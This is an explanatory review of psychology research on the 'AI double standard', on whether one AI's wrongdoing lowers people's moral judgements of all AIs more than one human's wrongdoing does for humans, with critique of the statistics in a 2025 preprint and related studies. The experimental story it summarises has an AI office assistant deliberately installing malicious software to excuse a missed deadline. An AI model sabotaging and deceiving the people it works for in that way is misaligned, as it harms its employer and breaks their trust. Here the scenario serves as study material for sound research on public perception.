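# The AI double standard: how blame for one AI spreads to all AIs

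## Moral spillover and how people judge a single AI

The "AI double standard" is people's tendency to generalize more from one AI's wrongdoing than from one human's. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) had Americans read a short invented story in which one AI or one human behaved either badly or unremarkably at work. People who read about the bad AI rated AIs in general as less moral and less deserving of moral concern than people who read about the unremarkable AI. Reading about the bad human made no clear difference to ratings of humans in general.

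How surprising this is depends on what psychologists already knew about how moral judgements pass from one person to another and how people judge a machine that does wrong.

### Spillover among humans

Moral spillover is the transfer of a moral judgement from one individual to others, for instance from one AI or human to the group it belongs to. Some researchers use the term more broadly. In *Moral Spillover in Human-AI Interaction*, Manoli and Pauketat (2023) apply it to any transfer of moral attitudes or behaviour from one setting to another. Their examples include households that start saving water after they start saving energy, and children with a pet dog who treat a robot dog better than other children do. The double standard concerns the spread of negative judgements from one individual to others, which psychologists sometimes call moral taint.

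Manoli and colleagues cite *Blood is thicker* (Uhlmann, Zhu and colleagues, 2012) as evidence of taint among humans. It reports three small experiments about blood relatives. In the first, 106 undergraduates read about Sal, a lottery winner whose grandfather had owned a factory that exploited its workers, especially one family. Sal could give some of the money to that family's children or to a hunger charity. Some students were told that the grandfather was related to Sal only by marriage. On a nine-point scale, where lower numbers meant favouring the victims' family, the average answer was 4.15 when the grandfather was a blood relative and 5.28 when he was related by marriage.

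The second experiment was about a murder caught on camera and two suspects who both looked exactly like the killer. The 191 participants were more willing to keep both men in custody when they were long-lost identical twins than when they were unrelated look-alikes. In the third, 58 people read about Dennis, an adopted man who discovers a family link to a war criminal. They agreed more strongly that Dennis was "tainted" or stigmatized if the criminal was his biological father (3.57 out of 7) than if the criminal had only married his mother (2.69).

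Manoli and colleagues summarize all this by saying that people held a criminal's relatives morally responsible for the crime. I̶t̶ ̶i̶s̶

 a stronger claim than the data support. Uhlmann and colleagues doubted that their participants would openly endorse guilt by blood, so in the first two experiments they measured it indirectly, through restitution and custody. When they did ask directly, the average answer stayed below the midpoint of the scale even for the biological son. The typical participant leaned towards denying that Dennis was tainted, and simply denied it less firmly when the two men shared blood.

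Kinship also differs from the case of AI. Uhlmann and colleagues studied transfer from one person to one relative, and offered two explanations: mere association, and a common-sense belief that living things pass an inner essence to their offspring. We can't tell from either explanation how far a judgement should spread across a group as wide as "humans" or "AIs". Research on contact between social groups comes closer because it covers transfer from an individual to a group, though of favourable judgements. As Manoli and colleagues point out, a friendly encounter with one member of another group often improves people's view of the whole group.

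### Agency and patiency

Moral judgements are broadly about either moral agency or moral patiency. Moral agency is the ability to make moral or immoral choices. A nurse who steals from a patient is a moral agent, and we blame the nurse for the theft. Moral patiency is the ability to be harmed or benefited by others' actions, and so to deserve moral concern. A newborn baby is a moral patient, although we wouldn't blame it for anything it did.

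Manoli and colleagues split agency further into negative moral agency (how far someone is expected to act immorally) and positive moral agency (how far someone is expected to act morally). A high score for negative moral agency means that participants expect bad behaviour, not that they think the AI has a greater capacity for choice. They also measured moral patiency, the degree to which someone deserves concern and good treatment. All three were scored from 1 to 7.

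Logically, a bad act need not affect patiency. A thief with a broken leg feels as much pain as anyone else would. Manoli and Pauketat similarly hold that how an AI acts does not necessarily determine whether it is owed moral treatment. But in four experiments with 421 participants, Hongbo Yu and colleagues (2023) found that people felt less compassion for someone who had behaved immorally, even when the bad behaviour had nothing to do with the person's suffering. If the same holds for machines, one act of sabotage by a chatbot could lead people to expect more sabotage and also weaken whatever claim to decent treatment they had granted it. Nobody had tested the second effect on an AI before the double-standard experiments.

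### Do people blame an AI more than a human?

People don't consistently judge machines more harshly than humans, so harshness alone can't fully explain the double standard.

The best-known evidence that people judge AIs more harshly than humans comes from research on self-driving cars. In *Why Is Artificial Intelligence Blamed More?*, Hong, Wang and Lanz (2020) gave a story about a car accident to 284 people (Manoli and colleagues misreport the figure as 248). They varied whether the driver was an AI or a human, whether the driver was male or female, and whether the victim lived or died. Participants blamed the AI driver more than the human one, and blamed both more when the victim died. The driver's gender made no significant difference. Hong and colleagues attributed the extra blame to how unlike us the AI seems.

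Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, found nearly the opposite. Their 513 participants read about "Jarvis", who manages potato fields and uses a fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was described as a human employee, a subcontracting company or a robot able to make its own decisions. The story also varied in whether Jarvis knew about the pollution and in how it ended. Either a dry season left many people ill, or heavy rain diluted the chemical and nobody suffered.

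Participants rated the act as about equally wrong whether a robot, a human or a company did it. Their blame depended more on whether Jarvis knew, which accounted for roughly 22% of the variation after setting the other factors aside, than on the kind of agent, which accounted for about 4%. But when people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than they blamed the human or the company. They also blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did, a pattern that Stuart and Kneer call the inverse outcome effect. I would put more weight on the comparison between agents when people fell ill than on the inverse outcome effect, which only just reached statistical significance when the robot knew (p = .047) and missed it when the robot did not (p = .078).

 

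In an early version of the paper, Stuart and Kneer offered explanations for why worse harm would bring less blame. They favoured the idea that when there are real victims, people look for a human who is really responsible, so that the blame does not disappear. This would avoid what philosophers call a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody can properly answer. Stuart and Kneer also suggested that blame serves to teach or deter, and that publicly unplugging a guilty robot would not deter other robots. They did not test any of these explanations.

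The two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute their disagreement to a single cause, and the wider literature is just as mixed. Stuart and Kneer review studies based on the trolley problem, where an agent can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. In these studies, people tended to blame humans more for acting and machines more for failing to act. Manoli and colleagues add that people feel less outrage at an algorithm that discriminates than at a human who does.

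Newer work helps explain the inconsistency. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) used stories about driving, medicine and the military in which a human and a machine acted independently in the same scene. Across three studies with 628 participants, people blamed whichever agent broke a norm, and they blamed humans and machines to the same extent. In the third study, more blame for one agent meant less for the other, so the blame a machine receives may depend a good deal on who else is present.

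How much people blame an AI also depends on how much of a mind they see in it. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, December 2024) reports three studies of moral violations by AI, several modelled on real incidents, such as photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas. In the first study, 180 participants divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. Each extra point of perceived mind, on a seven-point scale, was associated with about 4 percentage points more for the AI and about 3 fewer for the company. The shares had to add up to 100%, so a larger share for the AI meant a smaller one for someone else, and a correlation cannot show that perceived mind caused the shift. Joo therefore dropped the cap in the second study and manipulated perceived mind directly, by giving an AI a name, a height, a dog and a favourite film. Joo concluded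 from the experiments that seeing a mind in an AI increases blame. The data are from January and February 2022, before ChatGPT, and people's sense of what an AI is may have changed a lot since.

### From one system to others

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to distrust an algorithm, or to judge its mistakes more harshly than a human's, even when it performs as well as the human or better. In the classic demonstration (Dietvorst et al., 2015), participants became less willing to rely on a forecasting algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it had outperformed the human forecaster.

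Part of this aversion may be a dislike of new things. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, tested this in two studies with 1,199 participants. In the first, a college admissions officer or an algorithm had to identify 30 students who would fail to graduate, and missed 16. Some participants read that human officers were the convention, having been in use for ten years and across most of the sector, while others read the same about algorithms. Participants rated the errors on a six-point scale of seriousness and concern. When humans were the convention, the algorithm's errors scored 5.01 and the human's 4.23. When algorithms were the convention, the scores were 4.91 and 4.60.

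The gap shrank from 0.78 to 0.31, mostly because participants became harsher on the human. They became only slightly kinder to the algorithm. The errors were also mistaken predictions rather than wrongdoing, so the result applies to moral blame only by analogy.

A more important limit for the double standard is that all of these studies concern only the system that made the mistake. Researchers measure blame by comparing ratings of one AI with ratings of one human after the same act. They measure spillover by comparing ratings of the wider group after a bad act with ratings of that group after a neutral one, and a double standard exists if the difference is larger for AIs than for humans. Blame and spillover don't have to go together. Someone might blame a self-driving car severely but attribute the crash to that one manufacturer. Someone else might excuse the farm robot because a human programmed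 it, and still decide that farm robots in general are unsafe. We therefore can't tell from how harshly or leniently people judge one machine what they will think of the next. Longoni, Cian and Kyung had taken up this question for government algorithms under the name of algorithmic transference.

### Where the experiments came from

The three researchers behind the double-standard experiments work at the Sentience Institute, an American research organization that studies how societies widen their moral circle, the set of beings whose interests they take into account. The institute is particularly interested in artificial sentience, the possibility that some future AIs will have experiences that matter morally. *Psychological Perspectives Relevant to Artificial Sentience* (Pauketat, 2021) describes widening the circle as a key strategy for reducing s-risks, or risks of suffering on a vast scale.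 The institute also surveys public opinion. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) describes the survey as a measure of how people perceive different types of AI, especially sentient ones.

The institute thus has a stake in how people treat AIs, which helps explain why its researchers measured moral patiency alongside blame. In May 2023 Manoli and Pauketat reviewed what psychologists knew about spillover and AI. Much of their evidence was about good impressions, such as friendly contact with one robot improving attitudes to robots in general. They worried that if negative attitudes towards one AI also spread to all AIs, future sentient AIs might find it harder to gain moral consideration, especially if people hold AIs to a different standard. They cited a study in which people saw a mistreated robot that fought back as more abusive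 than a mistreated human who did the same.

In their review, Manoli and Pauketat called for research on how and when positive and negative attitudes transfer to AIs. They and Anthis, who had edited the review, later tested the transfer of negative attitudes.

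## The two experiments and what they found

Manoli and colleagues ran the same basic experiment twice, with participants from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Each participant read one of four versions of a story about an office assistant, assigned at random. The assistant is either an AI or a human. In the two immoral versions, the assistant is late with a task and deliberately installs malicious software to have an excuse. In the two neutral versions, the assistant does ordinary work.

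Manoli and colleagues deliberately kept the story generic so that it could apply to almost any workplace. It mentions a "department" and a "work deadline", and the AI does much the same things as the human, such as solving problems and doing calculations.

Participants rated chatbots only after reading. When a rating "rises" in these experiments, it means that people who read about the bad assistant gave higher ratings than those who read about the ordinary one.

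### What the participants rated

Participants rated both the assistant and the group it belonged to. They rated moral patiency by saying how much they agreed with six statements, such as "Robots/AIs deserve to be treated with respect". Manoli and colleagues adapted these from the AIMS survey, where Pauketat and colleagues use them to measure concern for how sentient AIs are treated. Agreeing with the statements doesn't commit people to much. In the 2021 AIMS survey of 1,232 Americans, about 75% agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, but only 48% agreed that they belong in the moral circle.

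To cross-check the two agency scales, Manoli and colleagues also asked directly about moral character on a scale from 0 to 100, with questions such as "How moral or immoral are chatbot assistants, in general?"

Answers within each of the three main scales were consistent (Cronbach's alpha, which has a maximum of 1, ranged from .81 to .95). The agency scales agreed less well with an older measure of perceived moral agency. In the first study, negative moral agency correlated with the older measure at nearly −.6 for a single assistant but only about −.33 for a group. The weaker correlation for groups is a slight concern because the group ratings are the ones that matter for the double standard.

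None of these questions measures blame or trust. Participants reported how they expected other AIs to behave and how they thought other AIs should be treated. *2024 End of Year Summary* (Anthis, 2024) says that they "judged the AI group for the actions of one", which sounds like guilt by association, but someone can expect more sabotage from chatbots without blaming the others for what one chatbot did. The experiments also didn't ask participants whether they would still rely on a different AI. It's reasonable to guess that they would rely on it less, but the experiments can't confirm that.

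Manoli and colleagues had three hypotheses. The first two were that a bad act would worsen ratings of the assistant and ratings of its group. The third was that the effect on the group would differ between AIs and humans, which statisticians call an interaction. The researchers didn't predict which effect would be larger.

### Chatbots and personal assistants

The first study had 720 participants. The assistant had no name and was either a chatbot or a human personal assistant. Participants then rated only the assistant's own group, either chatbot assistants or human assistants.

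One dishonest assistant was enough to make people rate its whole group worse, whether it was a chatbot or a human. Negative moral agency rose from 2.74 to 3.93 for chatbots and from 2.67 to 3.49 for human assistants. Patiency fell by almost the same amount in both groups, from 3.82 to 3.45 for chatbots and from 5.89 to 5.53 for humans.

There was no significant double standard on any of the three measures. For patiency, there was no sign of one (p = .94). The result for negative moral agency is less clear. It rose by 1.19 points for chatbots and 0.82 for humans, and the interaction narrowly missed significance (p = .07). This doesn't show that the two increases were equal. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard errors suggests that the extra increase for chatbots could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about three-quarters of a point.

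The preprint seems to have swapped two numbers for positive moral agency. It reports a fall from 5.05 to 4.08 for chatbots and from 4.63 to 4.40 for human assistants, which would mean that chatbots lost about four times as much as humans and that the first study found a large double standard. But the preprint's overall averages, 4.36 for chatbots and 4.71 for humans, are only possible if the neutral figures are switched. Chatbots then fall from 4.63 to 4.08 and humans from 5.05 to 4.40, which fits the reported lack of any interaction (p = .58).

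### Ezal, and AIs and humans in general

In the second study, with 684 participants, the assistant was called Ezal. Manoli and colleagues picked the name after a pilot in which 124 people found it less human than "Jordan" and less machine-like than "XZ103". Ezal was described as either "a human assistant" or "a smart artificial assistant". This time, all participants rated both AIs in general and humans in general, whichever Ezal they had read about.

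The table shows how people rated the group that the assistant belonged to, in both studies.

| Study and group | Measure | Neutral story | Immoral story | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: chatbot assistants | Negative agency | 2.74 | 3.93 | +1.19 |
| 1: human assistants | Negative agency | 2.67 | 3.49 | +0.82 |
| 2: AIs in general | Negative agency | 2.51 | 3.61 | +1.10 |
| 2: humans in general | Negative agency | 4.05 | 4.15 | +0.10 |
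| 1: chatbot assistants | Patiency | 3.82 | 3.45 | −0.37 |
| 1: human assistants | Patiency | 5.89 | 5.53 | −0.36 |
| 2: AIs in general | Patiency | 4.28 | 3.65 | −0.63 |
| 2: humans in general | Patiency | 6.59 | 6.34 | −0.25 |

The result for negative moral agency is the strongest evidence for the double standard. One bad AI raised expected immorality among AIs by 1.10 points, and one bad human raised it among humans by 0.10, which is well within chance. (People still expected more immorality from humans than from AIs, even after reading about the bad AI.)

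All three interactions were significant but small by the usual measure. Partial eta squared, the share of the variation that an effect explains once the other factors are set aside, was about .04 for negative moral agency and about .01 for patiency. But the spillover among AIs was large by psychologists' usual standards, with an increase of 1.10 points, or roughly 0.8 of a standard deviation.

The figures for positive moral agency contain another error. The preprint gives averages for AIs of 4.95 after the neutral story and 4.73 after the immoral one, but an overall average of 4.71. An overall average can't be lower than both of its components. If the neutral figure is right, the immoral one should be about 4.46. The interaction would probably not be significant with 4.73, but it clearly would be with 4.46. Even then, it would be weaker than the preprint reports. The reported test statistic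 (28.50) is identical to the one for negative moral agency and looks like a copying error. The study's raw data should show which figures are correct.

In the first study, people who read about a chatbot never rated humans, so a story about sabotage might simply have put them in a bad mood and made them think worse of everybody. In the second, everyone rated both AIs and humans, which let Manoli and colleagues compare each person's ratings of the two groups. They report that the double standard remained. It also remained after they adjusted for running many tests and for differences between participants, such as how readily people attribute human qualities to things and whether they believe AIs could ever be sentient.

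### Did one bad human really make no difference?

Manoli and colleagues report that one human's wrongdoing did not affect how people saw humans in general. Their results support this claim for negative moral agency, but it is more doubtful for moral patiency.

Patiency for humans in general fell by 0.25 points, which the preprint reports as far from significant (p = .47). But the standard error of each average, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is only 0.05. By a rough calculation from these rounded numbers, the fall is about 3.5 times its own standard error, which would normally be strong evidence of a real change.

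The main reason for the conflict is the choice of test. Manoli and colleagues used Tukey's test, which assumes that ratings are equally spread out in all four conditions and pools them into a single estimate. But participants largely agreed that humans deserve good treatment and disagreed a lot about AIs, so their ratings of AIs varied about twice as much. Pooling makes the human averages look less certain than they are. With pooling, the fall is only about 2 standard errors, which is not significant after Tukey's correction for making several comparisons. The same rough calculation gives a p-value of about .2, though, so pooling doesn't fully explain the reported .47.

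One bad human probably made people slightly less concerned about humans in general. If so, the double standard for patiency is a difference of degree, since AIs lost 0.63 points and humans lost 0.25. The interaction, which is the right test for that difference, was significant (p = .01).

The patiency interaction was also close to the limit of what the study could detect. Manoli and colleagues planned for an 80% chance of detecting a small effect (a partial eta squared of about .01), but removing unusable responses lowered that chance to 75%. The interaction is about that small, so an identical study would miss it roughly one time in four.

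### How people judged the assistant itself

The double standard doesn't seem to come from harsher judgement of the individual AI. In the second study, ratings of negative moral agency rose about equally for the AI Ezal (2.79 points) and the human Ezal (2.88). The human's ratings fell further for positive moral agency (2.27 points against 1.55) and patiency (1.69 against 1.25). People thought much worse of the human saboteur, but didn't extend that judgement to humans in general.

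The preprint's text is unreliable where it compares the AI with the human. It reports that in the first study negative moral agency rose more for the chatbot than for the human, and its discussion presents this as agreeing with earlier research in which people judged AIs more harshly. But the average rose by 1.90 for the chatbot and 2.63 for the human. The discussion also reverses the second study's averages when it reports that the AI lost more positive moral agency and patiency than the human. In the first study, three of the four patiency figures for the individual assistants are identical to those for the groups, so the individual figures are best ignored.

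If the averages are right, the first study's results for chatbots and humans were a little less even than they seem. Negative moral agency rose by 1.90 for the individual chatbot and by 1.19 for chatbots in general, or 63% as much. For humans, the group's rise was only 31% of the individual's. Positive moral agency gives the same two percentages once the swapped averages are corrected. The two groups moved by similar amounts, but participants reacted less strongly to the individual chatbot than to the individual human, and carried a larger share of that reaction over to the group.

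This is only a hint. The comparison wasn't part of the planned analysis, and it assumes that a stronger reaction to an individual produces proportionally more spillover. People might instead lower their opinion of a group by a fixed amount after any serious offence.

### Why did the second study come out differently?

For negative moral agency, the two studies differ almost entirely in their results for humans. The increase for humans dropped from 0.82 points in the first study to 0.10 in the second, while the increase for AIs barely changed, from 1.19 to 1.10. For patiency, the results changed for both AIs and humans. The fall for AIs grew from 0.37 to 0.63, and the fall for humans shrank from 0.36 to 0.25.

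Manoli and colleagues had made three main changes at once, and any of them could have reduced the spillover among humans:

- They gave the assistant a name, which may have made the human seem more like a particular person and less like a typical assistant.
- They asked about all humans instead of human assistants. A dishonest assistant may tell us something about assistants, but very little about nurses, farmers or our own friends.
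- They asked everyone about both humans and AIs. Thinking about the two together may have reminded people how much humans differ from one another.

They also stopped defining the word "assistant", and the AI was no longer specifically a chatbot.

Manoli and colleagues suggest that all three main changes made the assistant seem less similar to the group, and that this mattered less for AIs because people see AIs as more alike. That may well be right, but the experiments can't show which change was responsible. The breadth of the group seems most likely, because "humans" is such a large category. A follow-up could test this by keeping Ezal's name and both sets of ratings, and asking half the participants about assistants and half about everyone.

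It's also unclear whether the two studies' results really differ, since a significant result and a non-significant one can be close together. For negative moral agency, the gap between AIs and humans grew from 0.37 to 1.00, or about 2.4 standard errors by a rough calculation, so the difference was probably real. For patiency, the gap grew by only about 1.5 standard errors, which could easily be chance. The participants may also have differed, since the studies used separate groups of people rather than one group split at random.

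### Who was left out

Manoli and colleagues excluded 139 people from the first study and 182 of the 866 they recruited for the second. Most had failed a comprehension check that asked whether the assistant was an AI or a human. The researchers set the exclusion rules in advance, so they couldn't have chosen the rules to improve the results. They acknowledge that more people failed than expected, and that the remaining participants may have been unusually attentive.

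A bigger worry is that the exclusions may have been uneven across conditions. The neutral human condition was the smallest of the four in both studies. In the second study it had 149 people, compared with 173 for the immoral human, 183 for the neutral AI and 179 for the immoral AI. If about 216 people started in each condition, the neutral human condition lost about 31% of them, and the others lost between 15% and 20%. Some of this difference could be due to chance if fewer people were assigned to that condition. But readers could easily have mistaken the neutral human for software, because the character was an assistant called Ezal who did calculations and nothing memorable.

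Random assignment makes the four conditions comparable, but uneven exclusions can undo that. The people who correctly identified the neutral human may have read more carefully than those in the other conditions, or may have had different ideas about what AIs can do. Every estimate of human spillover depends on this condition because it is the baseline for the immoral human. We can't tell whether the exclusions made the double standard look larger or smaller. Repeating the analysis with everyone who finished the survey, including those who failed the check, would show how much the exclusions matter.

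The participants who remained in the second study were 41 years old on average, half of them women and 70% white. Only about a fifth said they used AI or robotic devices at work, so most were imagining an AI colleague without ever having had one. All of them read about the same offence in the same kind of office and gave their ratings in the same session. Manoli and colleagues propose testing other settings, good deeds as well as bad ones, and whether the effect lasts for weeks or months.

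## Whether this is a double standard, and why people group AIs together

A double standard ordinarily means treating like cases differently without a good reason. Manoli and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for the larger change in ratings of AIs. Whether that difference is unfair depends on why people generalize more about AIs, which the experiments didn't test.

### Harsher in what sense?

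Manoli and colleagues conclude that "AIs are judged more harshly than humans when one agent morally transgresses". Reading about a transgression did raise expected immorality more for AIs than for humans, but the final ratings were still lower for AIs. Even after reading about the AI saboteur, people expected less immorality from AIs (3.61 out of 7) than other participants expected from humans after reading about an ordinary person (4.05). Reading about the bad AI closed about 70% of the gap between expectations of AIs and of humans.

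AIs scored far below humans on moral patiency even before the wrongdoing, which widened the gap only from 2.31 points to 2.69.

"More harshly" is therefore accurate if it means that one offence damages the reputation of AIs more than that of humans. Part of the reason may be that AIs had a better reputation to begin with. Manoli and colleagues point out that people expect AIs to be more competent than humans and to act less immorally, which would make an AI's sabotage more surprising. Their first study fits this explanation, because people who read the neutral stories expected about as much immorality from human assistants as from chatbots, and there was no significant double standard. If surprise is the cause, the double standard is an unusual kind of prejudice, since it comes from thinking better of AIs beforehand.

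### Do AIs all look alike?

Manoli and colleagues tentatively favour an explanation based on outgroup homogeneity, the tendency to see members of other groups as more alike than members of one's own. People who see AIs as interchangeable would treat one bad AI as strong evidence of what the rest are like.

Most of the evidence for this comes from Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023). *Algorithmic Transference* reports 13 preregistered experiments with 3,724 participants. In most of them, people read that either an algorithm or a human employee had made mistakes for a government agency, then judged how likely a different algorithm or employee was to make similar mistakes elsewhere. One story came from a real case in Arkansas, where an algorithm cut a disabled woman's home care from 56 hours a week to 32. Half the participants read that an algorithm had made the cut, and half read that a person had.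 The first group then rated how likely an algorithm in Kentucky was to get disability benefits wrong, and the second group rated how likely a person there was to do so.

The table gives the average answers, from 1 (unlikely to fail) to 7 (likely to fail).

| Experiment | Second algorithm | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits, news article | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Social security, news article | 4.81 | 4.30 |
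| Benefit fraud, news article, technology workers | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| Unemployment benefits, similarity also rated | 5.44 | 4.77 |
| Unemployment benefits, nothing said about variety | 5.28 | 4.39 |
| Unemployment benefits, told that the group is varied | 4.64 | 4.45 |
| Disability benefits, compared with human oversight | 5.39 | 4.60 |

In the three news-article experiments, the difference was about half a point, or 0.35 standard deviations. This is modest, but it appeared in a nationally representative sample and among people who worked or had trained in technology.

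To find out why, Longoni and colleagues asked 502 people how similar the algorithms, or the employees, in different agencies were likely to be. Participants rated algorithms 5.60 out of 7 for similarity and employees 4.46. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect operates through another variable, perceived similarity accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67-point difference in expected failure. However, participants rated similarity after predicting the second failure, so their predictions may have influenced their ratings. Someone who had just said that Arkansas's algorithm would probably fail like Michigan's may have rated the two as similar to be consistent.

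A better test is to change how similar the algorithms seem. Longoni and colleagues told some participants that states use different contractors and that the resulting algorithms have very little in common. Expected failure for the second algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, which was no longer significantly different from the figure for people. Saying the same about employees changed nothing, perhaps because participants already thought of people as varied. Longoni and colleagues argue that a general dislike of algorithms, or a higher standard for them, would have kept expected failure high even after participants were told this. Simple algorithm aversion is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect.

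Similarity may not be the whole explanation either. In a separate check, the statement cut the perceived similarity of algorithms from 5.34 to 2.63, well below the 4.46 that employees had scored earlier. If only similarity mattered, participants should then have expected fewer failures from the second algorithm than from the second employee, but they didn't. One possible reason is that everyone had read that 35% to 40% of benefit calculations are wrong, which limited how optimistic they could sensibly be.

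Two other results are harder to interpret. When a person would make the final decision with the second algorithm's help, expected failure dropped to 4.30, about the same as for a human working alone. Longoni and colleagues think the human's presence stops people from seeing the system as an outsider, but participants may have assumed that a human checker would catch mistakes. In another experiment, with 400 people, the difference between algorithms and humans was clear only among those who scored above about 3.2 out of 5 for discomfort with new technology. This suggests that attitudes to technology play some part, though they can't explain everything.

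None of these experiments had a neutral story for comparison. Without one, a high rating for the second algorithm could reflect either the first algorithm's failure or participants' existing belief that algorithms are bad at this kind of work. Giving everyone the same error rate reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Manoli and colleagues did include a neutral story, but they didn't ask participants how similar AIs seemed. So no experiment has yet both measured perceived similarity and included a neutral story.

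Manoli and colleagues found no significant double standard in their first study, while Longoni and colleagues did find an asymmetry, but these results may not conflict. The first study couldn't rule out a gap of up to about three-quarters of a point between chatbots and human assistants, and most of the gaps that Longoni and colleagues found are smaller than that. Manoli and colleagues suggest that their first study found no significant double standard because human personal assistants are a narrow occupational group and so also seem alike. But people who calculate unemployment benefits are a narrow occupational group too, and Longoni and colleagues found an asymmetry there. To explain both results by similarity, we would need the further assumption that personal assistants seem interchangeable and benefits officers do not.

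Even if perceived similarity drives the effect, AIs may seem alike for reasons other than being outsiders. In a preliminary survey of 300 people, participants rated algorithms at 1.86 out of 7 for belonging to the same group as themselves, against 5.34 for humans. But the survey doesn't show that this is why AIs seem alike to people. People might see AIs as alike because they know little about them, or because AIs really are alike.

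### The belief that AIs can't learn

*Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, each in a different context, in which people also generalized more from an AI's error than from a comparable human error. The paper attributes this to a different cause, the belief that AI is inflexible and cannot learn from its mistakes.

The belief easily explains why people would expect the same AI to fail again, but it needs a further assumption to explain why they would expect a different AI to fail. Perhaps people see an AI's error as a defect in the technology that will remain until somebody redesigns it, and a human's error as a lapse that the next person can avoid.

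Whether people see AI errors as built in remains an open question. Longoni and colleagues tested whether people generalize more about algorithms because they put an algorithm's failure down to something internal and lasting, and found no sign of it. But they asked participants whether the algorithm or person had carried out *the task* for internal reasons, such as intrinsic motivation, or external ones, not what had caused *the mistake*. A participant could believe that a faulty design caused the error and still answer that the algorithm did its calculations for external reasons, because a state agency was using it.

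The belief that AIs are rigid is less convincing as an explanation of the double standard itself. The AI in Manoli and colleagues' story acts on purpose rather than failing to correct an error. People who think AIs are rigid might even see such a scheme as untypical of them.

### How much one example should count

People also have much less experience with AIs than with humans, and Manoli and colleagues suggest that this makes opinions about AIs less settled. Suppose you have seen an AI make ten moral choices, two of them bad, so you expect bad behaviour 20% of the time. One more bad choice raises that to 3 out of 11, or 27%. If you had instead seen humans make 1,000 such choices, 200 of them bad, you would also expect 20%, but one more bad choice would make it 201 out of 1,001, which is still about 20%.

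In general, if a fraction *p* of *n* earlier acts were bad, one more bad act raises the expected rate of bad acts by (1 − *p*)/(*n* + 1). This is the standard Bayesian answer for the simplest case, where every act counts equally. Someone who follows this rule for both groups is applying one standard, even though their opinion of AIs moves about 90 times as far, so unequal updating is not necessarily bias.

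The formula also gives a rough idea of whether surprise alone could explain the larger rise for AIs. If we treat the seven-point scale as running from 0% to 100%, people who read the neutral stories expected bad behaviour about 25% of the time from AIs and 51% from humans. With equal experience of both, this difference would make the rise for AIs only about one and a half times the rise for humans. The actual rise was about eleven times as large, although the rise for humans was so close to zero that this ratio is very uncertain. By the same rough conversion, ratings of AIs moved as if participants had seen only about three earlier cases.

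Three cases is not many, given that nearly half of the participants owned an AI or robotic device. But a device that plays music or vacuums the floor is rarely in a situation where it could betray its owner, so most participants may have had almost no relevant experience. There is also evidence that people understand AIs less well than they understand each other. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports that Americans predicted other people's choices considerably more accurately than they predicted a generative AI's.

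Limited experience would also explain why one bad human assistant lowered people's opinions of human assistants. Everyone knows many people, but few have had a personal assistant.

People may group AIs together because they have little experience with them. Two findings from Longoni and colleagues' experiments seem to count against this explanation. Technology workers generalized about as much as everyone else, and the difference between algorithms and humans didn't depend on how well participants did on a 16-question test about AI. But knowing what an algorithm is differs from having watched many of them at work. Longoni and colleagues concede that their test didn't cover everyday experience with assistants such as Alexa and Siri, and that people have more insight into how humans vary than into how AIs do. Manoli and colleagues' published data would allow a first check, because participants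 reported how often they interact with AIs. If thin experience is the cause, daily users should have changed their minds less.

One limit to this defence of the participants is that the story was invented, so the AI's crime is not evidence about real AIs. The story may still have changed what participants pictured when they answered. An AI that schemes to avoid work suggests machines with motives of their own, and participants may have rated "AIs, in general" with such machines in mind. The human story couldn't change what they pictured in the same way, because everybody already knows what a human is.

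The argument also applies only to predictions, not to moral patiency. Past sabotage is a reason to expect more sabotage, but it is no reason to think that AIs that had no part in it deserve worse treatment.

### How alike AIs really are

If AIs resemble each other more than humans do, generalizing from one to the rest is partly justified. The best evidence concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer, using data from more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

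Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. The errors of more accurate models were also more alike, even when the models came from different companies and had different architectures. So as models improve, their remaining errors may become more similar.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and human students would also cluster on those. Faulty test questions can also produce agreement. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got "wrong", and traced some of the most complete agreement to flaws in the test.

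A comparison with humans is more useful. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the forecasting errors of three models from different companies on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 1 would mean they rose and fell in perfect step. For human forecasters, it is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. The human range comes from earlier research that used different questions, but the gap is large enough that this is unlikely to explain all of it.

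So people who assume that one chatbot's mistake is evidence about other chatbots are probably right. The inference is much weaker for "AIs, in general", which includes vacuum cleaners, self-driving cars and fraud detectors. Longoni and colleagues note that American agencies either build their own systems or buy them from various contractors, so a bad benefits algorithm in Michigan is weak evidence about one in Arkansas. The evidence would be stronger if agencies started to run their decisions through the same few language models. And systems that make the same mistakes on exam questions don't necessarily share a tendency to sabotage an employer.

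Real similarity between AIs also can't explain why people group them together unless those people know about it. Most participants had presumably never heard of correlated errors, so they may have reached a partly correct conclusion for a poor reason.

### Whether people can tell AIs apart

People distinguish between kinds of AI when researchers ask about each separately. Ladak, Wilks and Anthis (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, had 975 participants rate 26 entities, both AI and non-AI. Participants thought ChatGPT was about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. They gave AIs in general low to moderate scores for abilities such as planning and acting, somewhere between inanimate objects and ants.

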